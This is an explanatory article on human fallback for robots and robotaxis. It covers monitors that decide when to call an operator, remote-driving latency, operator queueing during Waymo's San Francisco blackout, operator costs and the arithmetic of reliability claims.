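An agent can ask for help, a separate program can monitor it and call a person, or a person can watch it and step in. Waymo relies on requests from the car. Staff don't have to watch a car while it is driving well, but this method works only if the car's software detects the problem. The agents in *ProSoftArena*, for instance, hardly ever asked for help.

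A person watching an agent can catch mistakes that the software misses, but they have to pay attention through long stretches when nothing happens, and they can't watch many agents at once.

A separate automated monitor avoids the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. But it usually receives the same camera images as the policy and often shares its training data, so both may miss the same problem.

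### ThriftyDAgger's rule for asking

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a rule that robotics papers still cite: the robot asks a person to take over if either of two scores is too high.

One score measures how novel a situation is. The researchers train several versions of the policy, each on a different random sample of human demonstrations, and the score is the variance of the versions' outputs. The versions output almost the same movement in a familiar situation, but their outputs diverge in an unfamiliar one because no demonstration covers it.

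The other score measures risk. A second learned program estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from where it is now, and the risk is one minus that estimate. Risk matters because the robot can also fail in familiar situations. It may have seen many demonstrations of a ring going over a peg and still wedge the ring against the side.

The user chooses a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of time steps. The software then sets each threshold at the level that only the top 1% of all the robot's scores so far exceed. Novelty and risk each get their own 1%, so the robot can ask for help about twice as often as budgeted. In the ring experiment, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

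The rule for returning control to the policy is stricter, requiring that the person's action and the policy's nearly agree and that the risk be below its median. If one threshold governed both directions, control could flip back and forth whenever the score hovered around it.

With a person available to help, the simulated robot threaded the ring in all 20 test runs. It succeeded in 12 of 20 without the novelty score and 18 of 20 without the risk score, but each version had also trained its own policy, so detection wasn't the only difference. The robot also succeeded in all 20 runs when a person watched it and chose when to intervene.

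Watching worked much less well with three robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots at once, and when they had to decide for themselves when to intervene, the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. When the robots asked for help under ThriftyDAgger's rule, they completed 9.2, and participants intervened less often (7.9 times instead of 10.6). Participants also had time to play a memory card game between requests. But a simulated robot holding a ring can wait as long as necessary, so a late response only delayed the task.

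### A monitor that compares the robot with its past successes

Many newer robot policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time. After a missed grasp, they may keep producing smooth movements that achieve nothing. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) built a monitor to catch this on a real two-armed robot.

The monitor stores camera images and movements from the policy's training runs. Five times a second, it finds the stored images that best match what the robot's cameras show. It then calculates how close the match is, using the camera with the worst match, and how far the planned movements differ from those the robot made at the stored moments. A poor image match should show that a box has moved, and a large difference in movements should show that the policy is about to do the wrong thing in a scene that looks normal.

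Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by running the monitor on six successful demonstrations kept out of training. A check fails if the image match is worse or the planned movement is more unusual than in 95% of these normal cases. The person takes over only after two failed checks in a row.

One failed check isn't enough to justify an alarm, because checks can fail by chance during a healthy run. Suppose 5% of them do. At five checks a second, a monitor that reacted to every failure would raise a false alarm about every four seconds. If it reacted only to two failures in a row, and the failures were unrelated, it would raise one roughly every 80 seconds. Waiting for the second failure adds a fifth of a second's delay.

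The researchers tested the monitor while the robot opened the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 cm, which made the robot miss, and in ten others they changed nothing. They also adapted two earlier monitors to the same robot. LazyDAgger estimates how much the policy's action differs from a person's, and RND-DAgger measures only novelty.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Normal runs interrupted |
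|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without the image score | 0% | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without the movement score | 90% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger | 80% | 90% |

The second row shows that one column can mislead when read alone. Without the image score, the monitor never interrupted any run, so it never interrupted a normal one.

AutoIntervene's perfect result comes from very few runs. A monitor that interrupted one normal run in four would still produce ten clean runs in a row about 6% of the time. Tang and Zhi also counted a failure as caught if the person took over within three seconds after the missed grasp. That delay is fine when the robot is handling a box lid, but too long when it has missed its grip on a pan of hot oil.

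In another test, the researchers lowered the object the robot was supposed to pick up, so the grasp missed although the scene looked almost the same. AutoIntervene caught this every time because it also tracks the robot's progress through the stored runs and calls a person when the robot reaches the end of them without success. Without that tracking, it caught the failure 30% of the time. The tracking detects a robot that keeps grasping at nothing, but only after it has done so for a while.

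The monitor may also be better than people at choosing when a human should take over and when to hand back control. After two rounds of training on the resulting corrections, policies succeeded in 80% of runs on average when the monitor had chosen the timing, compared with 68.6% when a person had.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also interrupts more healthy runs. Because failures are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

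Suppose a fleet carries out 100,000 tasks, of which 100 would fail. A sensitive monitor catches 95 of the failures but also raises false alarms on 2% of the healthy tasks, or about 2,000. Operators would answer about 21 false alarms for every real one, and might start to dismiss alarms without looking. A higher alarm threshold might cut the false alarms to 200 but catch only 70 failures, missing 30 instead of five.

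The right setting depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. A delivery robot that doesn't report being stuck might only deliver a cold meal, but if a car doesn't report that it can't interpret a school bus's signals, children may be in danger, and 21 false alarms would be acceptable to avoid that.

ThriftyDAgger's threshold doesn't take this into account, because it is set to fit a budget for people's time. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. A robot would then carry on alone at 3 a.m. in a situation where it would ask for help at noon. That may be acceptable for threading rings. A robot that can hurt someone should use a threshold based on the danger, and stop if nobody is free to answer.

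### Stepping in before the error

An operator could prevent more harm by seeing what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that shows the robot's planned path in the air in front of its gripper. If the path leads to the wrong place, the operator squeezes a trigger and takes over before the robot gets there.

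The robot plans 30 movements at 20 per second, and the software redraws the path every half second. The path extends 1.5 seconds ahead, so the operator has at most that long to notice a bad plan and react. This operator is in the same room as the robot, and a remote operator who saw the path 0.3 seconds late would lose a fifth of the warning.

The researchers measured how well policies performed after training on the corrections, not how many errors the operators prevented. When the policy only learned to copy the corrections, those made in advance worked better than ordinary ones on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on one. They did better on all four when training also used the plans the operator had rejected.

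Software can also do the monitoring. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when a learning robot needs correcting and to choose an automatic correction. The human intervention rate during training was 0.77%, compared with 54% for a method in which an operator made both decisions. A person was still present and could override the robot for safety.

### Adding up the time

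After an alarm, the remote operator has to receive video, understand the scene, decide what to do and send that decision back. The video arrives slightly late, and *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) points out that the network, the vehicle's software and its motors then delay the response.

Markey's office asked companies for their average and worst-case delays in one direction.

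| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms |

The figures are hard to compare because the office does not define where each company started and stopped measuring. A figure for the network alone would leave out the time to compress and display the video. The operator is also affected by the delay in both directions, which for Motional adds up to 380 milliseconds.

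Worst cases matter more than averages here. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its average, and the same may be true of the other companies. A storm or a crowded phone mast could cause the trouble and slow the connection at the same time.

Tesla's missing figure is the most serious gap, because its operators can drive its cars remotely. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether delay contributed to any of Tesla's crashes under remote control.

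Distance is speed multiplied by time, so each part of the delay converts into metres:

| Source of delay | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds of transmission | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 1 second of human reaction | 4.5 m | 13.4 m |
| 7 seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene | 31 m | 94 m |

The one-second reaction assumes that the operator is already watching and understands the scene. Braking from 30 mph then takes roughly another 13 metres on a dry road, so an attentive remote driver would need about 30 metres to stop and a driver in the car about 26. The connection accounts for the difference. An operator who has only just joined is in a far worse position, because the car could travel most of the length of a football pitch before they understood the scene.

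The vehicle can also add a delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that a remotely driven vehicle took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, and that the steering system affects this response more than the network does. At 30 mph, the car would travel 10 metres in that time. The researchers consider their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph), which is close to Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

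### Experiments on delay

Markey's office writes that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 28-person simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues (2019). According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), participants drove about as well with an added delay of 150 milliseconds as with none. With 300 milliseconds added, they did clearly worse, especially when weaving between traffic cones, but they often coped in simple or slow manoeuvres.

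This supports a limit for remote driving and a looser one at low speed. It gives no limit for advice, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established one.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran a simulator study at the Technical University of Munich with 25 participants, mostly young and from the university. Each completed five drives past hazards such as a rolling box, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty railway barrier. Four of the drives combined an added delay of 100 or 300 milliseconds with low or moderate video quality. The other had no added delay and the best video quality.

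Even in that best case, the researchers measured a delay of 413 milliseconds between a steering input and its visible result on the screen. The other drives therefore had total delays of roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds, longer than any one-way delay the companies gave.

Participants corrected their steering more often with the longer delay. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but the plausible range ran from 31% fewer crashes to more than seven times as many, so we can't tell from this experiment whether delay causes crashes. Even with 100 milliseconds of added delay, the model's estimate was 0.28 crashes per drive when video quality was low, or about one crash every three or four drives.

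Video quality affected how well people coped with delay. With 300 milliseconds added and the moderate video, participants' average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. The researchers could not establish the same result with the low-quality video. They also report that heart rates rose by about 12 beats a minute with the longer delay, and propose using such signals to detect overload. The heart rate finding needs checking first, because their table also shows the time between heartbeats getting longer, which seems inconsistent with a faster heart rate.

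An earlier experiment they cite, by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), found that heavy compression slowed people's reactions. An operator with a blurred picture therefore loses time to network delay and more time working out what the picture shows.

All of these people drove in simulators, where they could not hurt anyone. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), another simulator experiment on delay, found participants' performance "good enough" but called for real-world studies of remote operation.

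### How long it takes to understand a scene

Psychologists call this understanding "situation awareness". An operator has to perceive what is there, work out what it means for the vehicle and predict what will happen next. The operator may spot a pedestrian at once but need longer to realize that she is about to cross.

The 7-second figure in the table comes from research on drivers. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite findings that people who had been looking away from the road in an automated car needed about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. In their own experiment, 32 people watched animated clips of different lengths from the driver's viewpoint while equipment tracked their eyes.

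A remote operator may well need longer than a distracted driver, who has at least been sitting in the car and has felt it slow down or turn. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, argues that remote operators will inevitably be less aware of the scene than someone in the vehicle.

Giving operators more information doesn't always help. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, people understood driving videos less well when they could also see the rear view. In another, people chose faster and more accurately when they watched all-round video in a headset instead of on a screen.

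Operators who only advise also need to be quick when traffic is moving. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) had 37 people act as remote assistants at a busy simulated junction. The study compared a driver's view with views from behind and directly above, measuring decision time, how close the vehicle came to oncoming traffic and how often it crashed. The camera view affected decision times, but no view was best in every scenario.

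Fog made the task harder, but boxes drawn around other road users from the vehicle's sensor data offset the added difficulty. In a study the year before, Schrank and colleagues found that such boxes reduced collisions when people approved a vehicle's left turn, particularly in fog.

When a remote operator only advises the vehicle, whether delay matters depends on how long the advice stays true. "The cones close the left lane" will still be right in ten seconds, but "It is clear to turn" may be wrong after one. Either the vehicle must check for traffic again as it moves, as Waymo says its cars do, or operators must never be asked that kind of question.

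### Which failures remote help can reach

Remote help can prevent harm only if the problem can be detected, the video sent and understood, and a decision made and sent back before the harm happens. When a child runs into the road, there isn't enough time. The Waymo in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph. Even if an operator had been watching, with a total delay of 0.3 seconds and a reaction time of one second, the car would have travelled another 10 metres before the brakes came on. At ordinary driving speeds, the vehicle itself has to handle collision avoidance.

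A remote operator who is already driving a car at walking pace can avoid some collisions, because at 2 mph the car moves only about a metre per second. Remote help can also arrive in time for a robot that keeps repeating a failed grasp, if a monitor detects the problem and each failed attempt is harmless.

Stopping gives the operator time. In Austin, the car was stationary when it sent the operator a question about the school bus, so the operator could have taken another half minute and only delayed an empty car. Software agents can give operators time in the same way by pausing before an irreversible action.

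The companies are therefore right that remote operators can't be responsible for split-second safety. But a stopped machine may still be in danger, like the Coco robot on the Miami railway tracks. It reportedly stood there long enough for even the slowest operator to understand the scene, so saving 100 milliseconds would have made no difference.

A regulator would therefore learn more from the time between a vehicle stopping and the operator's first useful action than from one-way delays. That time includes any delay in the alarm, any wait for a free operator and the seconds the operator spends working out what is happening. Companies should report the slowest cases separately, especially those in which the vehicle stopped somewhere dangerous.

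## How many agents one person can support

After a vehicle stops, part of the delay before an operator's first useful action is the wait for an operator to become free. On an ordinary day, a company can keep this wait short with surprisingly few operators, but during a power cut or a flood, hundreds of vehicles may need those same operators within minutes.

### Seventy operators for 3,000 cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, its cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. Waymo gave the same operator figure at a San Francisco hearing on 2 March, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet has since passed 4,000 vehicles and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian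 summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Waymo has not disclosed its current number of operators.

Waymo employs far more than 70 operators. Keeping 70 seats filled day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training.

With 70 operators for 3,000 cars, there are about 43 cars per operator. An article from The AV Market Strategist, republished by Human Progress (2026), treats this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting help. The ratio does rule out people secretly driving the cars. The cars travel four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 mph, which is an assumption, about 1,600 are driving at any moment, and 70 people could be helping only about 4% of them at once.

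But the ratio doesn't determine the help rate. If every operator were busy all the time and each request took a minute, they would answer 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. If they spent 99% of their shifts waiting for a request, they would answer one for every 570 miles. Both are consistent with 70 operators and 3,000 cars. To narrow the range, outsiders would need to know how busy the operators are and how long a typical request takes.

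### Ratios in China and for other robots

The same article says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it had reached one operator for every 20 vehicles and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of the year. The article concludes that Waymo is already near a level that most Chinese companies hope to reach.

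That comparison is unreliable. A ratio set by law shows how many people the regulator wanted, which may be many more than the cars needed. The companies may also count differently. Waymo's 43 cars per operator includes parked cars, and under the 15 mph assumption only about 23 would be driving. An operator who has to watch cars can cover fewer than one who only answers requests, even if the cars are equally capable.

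Companies have not disclosed comparable ratios for delivery and home robots. Where the operator controls the robot directly, each session occupies one person, so the number of operators needed depends on when customers want help. Suppose 1,000 home robots each need one hour of teleoperation a week. If the sessions were spread evenly around the clock, they would keep six operators busy. If every owner wanted a session between 6 and 9 p.m., the company would need 48. The company could reduce that peak by scheduling chores such as laundry for other times, which isn't possible for a car stopped in a junction.

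### How a queue forms

A queue's offered load is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. It equals the average number of operators needed at once. If 50 requests arrive every minute and each takes one minute, the load is 50. With 70 operators, someone is usually free, but requests sometimes bunch by chance, and then a few have to wait.

Telephone engineers calculate the share that wait with a formula called Erlang C. For a load *a* and *c* operators, where *a* is less than *c*, the probability that a new request has to wait is

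*W* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*).

The terms before the final *W* in the denominator give the relative likelihood of no requests in progress, one request, two requests and so on, up to one fewer than the number of operators. *W* covers every case in which all operators are busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that their lengths vary randomly around the average, and that any free operator can take any request.

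The figures below are invented, with requests that take one minute on average.

| Requests per minute | Operators | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 65 | 70 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 7 | 32% | 30 seconds |
| 75 | 70 | Nearly all, once a backlog forms | Over 4 minutes after an hour, and rising |

Between the first two rows, the number of requests rises by 30% and the share that wait rises almost ninetyfold, but nobody waits long until requests arrive faster than the operators can finish them. At 75 requests a minute, the operators finish only 70, so the backlog grows by five every minute. After about half an hour, a new request waits two minutes. After an hour, it has 300 requests ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. If the rate then drops back to 50 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 15 minutes.

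The third row describes a company a tenth of the size, with the same ratio of operators to requests. Almost a third of its requests wait, because a small team is less likely to have someone free when several requests arrive together. A start-up therefore needs more operators per car than Waymo to give the same service. Splitting a large team into certified specialists, as Waymo does, has a similar effect.

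### When one cause stops many cars

In a blackout, requests no longer arrive independently, because every car in the area meets dark traffic lights at the same time. If 800 cars in one city each sent a request every ten minutes, operators would receive 80 requests a minute. That would exceed the capacity of all 70 operators in the invented example, even if the cars were very good at their job and no other city needed help.

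Cars waiting for help can also make other cars wait. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that in images of San Francisco's blackout, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving one particular car first, since even perfect advice to a blocked car could achieve nothing. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car independently.

### The San Francisco power cut

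On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the filing, they then wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, operators took longer to answer, and some cars stayed where they were at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park cars or return them to the depot. It had been returning cars since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.

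The filing doesn't explain why cars that had coped since noon began sending so many requests at 5 p.m., about when it got dark. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, that would be about 20 a minute. Seventy operators taking one minute per request could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a confirmation. Either the requests were heavily bunched, they took much longer than a minute each, or fewer operators were available.

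Lost connections may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing doesn't mention lost connections and attributes the delays to the number of requests. Extra operators can shorten a queue of requests, but they can't help if a car has no signal.

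The delays also affected emergency services. At least three Waymos got in their way, according to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also made Waymo slower to answer the hotline that first responders use to report a car blocking them. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, GSMinfo reports.

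### What California counts as a stoppage

California requires robotaxi companies to report "stoppage events", stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo reported 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96%, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest manually. This is consistent with the city's count of at least 63 manual retrievals, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

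SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops, not cars. Walford's figure of nearly 1,600 stalled cars appears to rest on the same confusion. Only 829 cars were in the area, so they averaged about two stops each, and some may not have had a stop long enough to be counted.

Waymo argues that the number doesn't measure its effect on traffic. Some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because a car might have been stuck in congestion or waiting behind another stopped vehicle. The company says it can't always tell whether the operator's help was necessary unless an expert reviews the stop, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved were parked out of the way.

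These are fair objections to treating every stop as a blocked junction. Subtracting the number of stops on a normal Saturday would separate the blackout's effect from routine stops. Waymo reports stoppages to the commission every quarter but claims confidentiality for them, and it released the blackout figure as an exception. So the company has the comparison that would support its argument and has chosen not to publish it.

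The measure can also understate the problem. A two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once, and a car that blocks four junctions for 100 seconds each isn't counted at all. Even if every stop had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the 1,593 stops would total 53 hours. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The 96% figure doesn't reflect duration either, because it would include a car that blocks an ambulance for half an hour and then drives away.

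### Fewer questions or more operators

Most of Waymo's changes are meant to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now notify cars of a blackout in their area, so those cars send fewer confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo told the city that it had improved training for its emergency hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

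An earlier alert could have helped considerably in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Marking the area would work well in another blackout because it removes the shared cause of the requests. It would help much less in an earthquake, when cars might need help for different reasons, such as rubble, a crowd in the road or a damaged bridge that looks intact.

Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). He told Reuters (via Cyprus Mail) that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Cummings called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took nearly the opposite view, telling CBS News that the cars could have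 pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would be safer.

Riggs is right that more operators wouldn't have reached a disconnected car. But his solution depends on the car finding a safe place to stop, and hundreds of cars looking for a kerb at once may not all find one. Cummings's proposal would help if the cars stayed connected. A regulator could test both by making a company simulate a citywide emergency, first with a surge of requests and then with no mobile network, and report how many cars blocked a road.

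### Other mass stoppages in 2026

At the end of March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their cars were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually left without it.

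Remote advice couldn't have solved this if the driving systems themselves had failed, because the cars would have been unable to follow it. Baidu needed field crews on the road. A crew takes longer to send than remote advice and can clear only a few cars at a time.

The Waymos stuck in San Francisco's Fourth of July gridlock also needed field crews. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that about a dozen got stuck after the fireworks, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) reports dozens. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out. Even with free operators and a perfect connection, the cars would have had nowhere to go.

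Floods caused the next large disruption. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. on 18 November, a morning when its cars blocked flooded streets (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Five days later, it suspended service at 4 a.m., before more forecast storms arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

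Keeping cars off the road is the most reliable way to prevent a queue, and Waymo deserves credit for doing it early the second time. But it leaves riders without service in bad weather, when many of them would most want it, and it works only for events that someone can forecast.

### What operators cost

Remote operators appear to be a small part of the cost of a ride. Their pay is undisclosed, so the table uses an invented cost of $30 an hour and applies each ratio to Waymo's February fleet of 3,000 cars and 400,000 weekly rides.

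| Cars per operator | Operators on duty | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $12.60 |
| 20 | 150 | $1.89 |
| 30 | 100 | $1.26 |
| 43 | 70 | $0.88 |

Going from three cars per operator to 20 saves almost $11 a ride, enough to determine whether the business is viable, while going from 20 to 43 saves only about another dollar. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines, where wages are lower, so its actual cost may be well below 88 cents.

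The company also needs many other workers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises a 2024 cost model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, based partly on interviews with 27 experts. The model estimated that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. That cut is much smaller than one operator for 43 cars might suggest, because someone still has to clean, repair and retrieve the cars and answer passengers' questions. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) explains why the cleaning can be worse without a driver to deter bad behaviour.

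In the same model, a company's competitiveness depended more on how heavily it used its cars than on any other factor. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of the miles it now drives there carry no passenger. Empty cars can get stuck too, and if they need help as often as full ones, each paid mile has to cover the cost of help for almost two miles.

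Operators add little to the cost of each ride, so running with few spares saves little money. At the assumed $30 an hour, doubling Waymo's 70 operators would add 88 cents to each ride. Halving them would save 44 cents but could leave requests waiting on an ordinary afternoon. A company could spend less by training customer-support staff to answer simple questions, such as whether a traffic light is dark, and reassigning them when an alert sounds. But those staff might not be free in a blackout, because stranded passengers would be calling them too.

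## What a human fallback does for reliability, in numbers

A company with enough operators will want to tell customers, investors and regulators how reliable its service is. But "reliable" can refer to at least four different quantities, and a good figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Safety is measured by how often the hybrid system hurts someone or damages something, per mile or per task. Task completion is the share of accepted tasks that the system finishes correctly, with or without human help. Availability is the share of requests, or hours, for which the service is open. The unaided share is the proportion of accepted tasks that the agent finishes without human help.

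Suppose customers place 1,000 orders with a robot delivery company on an icy day. The company turns away 100 because some pavements are too slippery. Its robots deliver 891 of the other 900, including 711 without human help. One robot knocks over a pedestrian.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Availability | 900 of 1,000 orders accepted (90%) |
| Task completion | 891 of 900 accepted orders delivered (99%) |
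| Unaided share | 711 of 900 accepted orders (79%) |
| Safety | One person hurt in 900 accepted orders |

The company can truthfully advertise a 99% success rate. A customer may read that as the chance that an order will arrive, which was 89%. An investor may read it as how often the robots manage alone, and greatly underestimate the company's wage bill. The pedestrian may not affect the figure, because the robot could have gone on to deliver the meal.

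Companies and their critics both mix up these quantities. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page with the company's crash record, includes the question of whether the cars are really autonomous if people occasionally help them. That question is about the unaided share, but Waymo doesn't give that figure. It answers with its crash comparison, its outside audit and the role of remote help in letting it grow safely.

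The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey makes the reverse mistake by treating the help rate as a guide to how dangerous the cars are. A car that requests help every mile can be safer than one that never does, if it waits somewhere harmless for a correct answer.

The 96% that Waymo reported for the San Francisco blackout also includes cars that drove on only after an operator had answered their requests, so the unaided share was lower.

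### The residual failure rate

A human fallback mainly improves task completion. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent would fail on its own. A person can save a failing task only if someone or something notices the trouble in time, which has probability *d*, and the rescue then works, which has probability *r*. The fallback therefore saves a share *d* × *r* of the failing tasks, which lowers the overall failure rate from *p* to *p* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

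People also step in when the agent would have managed alone. Let *f* be the share of all tasks with such a needless intervention, and *h* the chance that it spoils the task. Adding these failures gives

residual failure rate = *p*(1 − *d* × *r*) + *f* × *h*.

Take an invented example with *p* = 5%, *d* = 95%, *r* = 98%, *f* = 3% and *h* = 1%. Out of 100,000 tasks, the agent alone would fail 5,000. Nobody notices 250 of these in time. Operators try to rescue the other 4,750 and fail with 2% of them, or 95. They also step in needlessly on 3,000 tasks and spoil 30 of those. In total, 375 tasks fail, a residual failure rate of 0.375%, or about one-thirteenth of the original rate.

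Perfect operators would save the 95 and the 30, but not the 250 that nobody noticed. However well the company trains its operators, its failure rate can't fall below *p*(1 − *d*), which is 0.25% here. Perfect detection with the same operators would leave 130 failures, so in this example the company should improve its detection first.

More sensitive detection usually brings more false alarms, though. Suppose raising *d* to 99% triples the needless interventions to 9% of tasks. Failures still fall, from 375 to 239, but interventions rise from 7,750 to 13,950, and the company needs many more operators.

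Needless interventions also matter more as the agent improves. If the agent alone failed only 20 tasks in 100,000 and nothing else changed, the operators would rescue about 19 and spoil 30, so the fallback would do more harm than good. With these numbers, that happens once *p* falls below about 0.03%, so a company with a very good agent needs its operators to step in less often or more carefully.

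The formula applies to one kind of failure at a time. *d* may be close to 100% for a robot stuck at a fence, but it is close to zero when a child runs into the road, because no remote operator can respond in time. So a company that cuts its undelivered meals to a thirteenth can't claim the same reduction in collisions.

### When detection and rescue get worse together

Both *d* and *r* can change from day to day, though giving each a single value suggests that they don't. In a blackout, *d* falls because requests wait in the queue until it is too late to help, and *r* falls because hurried operators with poor video make more mistakes.

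If *d* falls to 80% and *r* to 90%, the residual failure rate in the example rises from 0.375% to 1.43%. The agent will probably also get into trouble more often. If *p* rises to 20% at the same time, the residual rate reaches 5.63%, 15 times its normal level.

One such day in every 100 would account for about 13% of all failures, assuming the same number of tasks each day. The yearly average failure rate would still be only 0.43%. That average is a poor guide to what a city should prepare for, because the failures on the bad day would come within hours of each other and in the same streets, where stuck machines block one another and the fire brigade.

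### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a company tests its system *n* times without a single failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance is 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Running 300 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in 100, and a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such trials. A short demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, since even the system in the example above, which fails one task in 267, would complete 300 tasks without a failure about a third of the time.

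A robot that does 200 tasks a day would need 150 days for 30,000 trials. A fleet of 100 such robots would need two days, but the trials would hardly be independent. Two mild days in May wouldn't test the robots on ice, and the robots might all share a fault that appears only in rain. The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Even a million successful trials wouldn't show how the system copes with a network failure if none of them took place during one.

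Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, wrote the classic statement of this problem for cars, *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same 3/*n* rule, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into public use.

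Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to their figure. But it drove those miles while carrying passengers, and its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the rule for trials with no failures doesn't apply.

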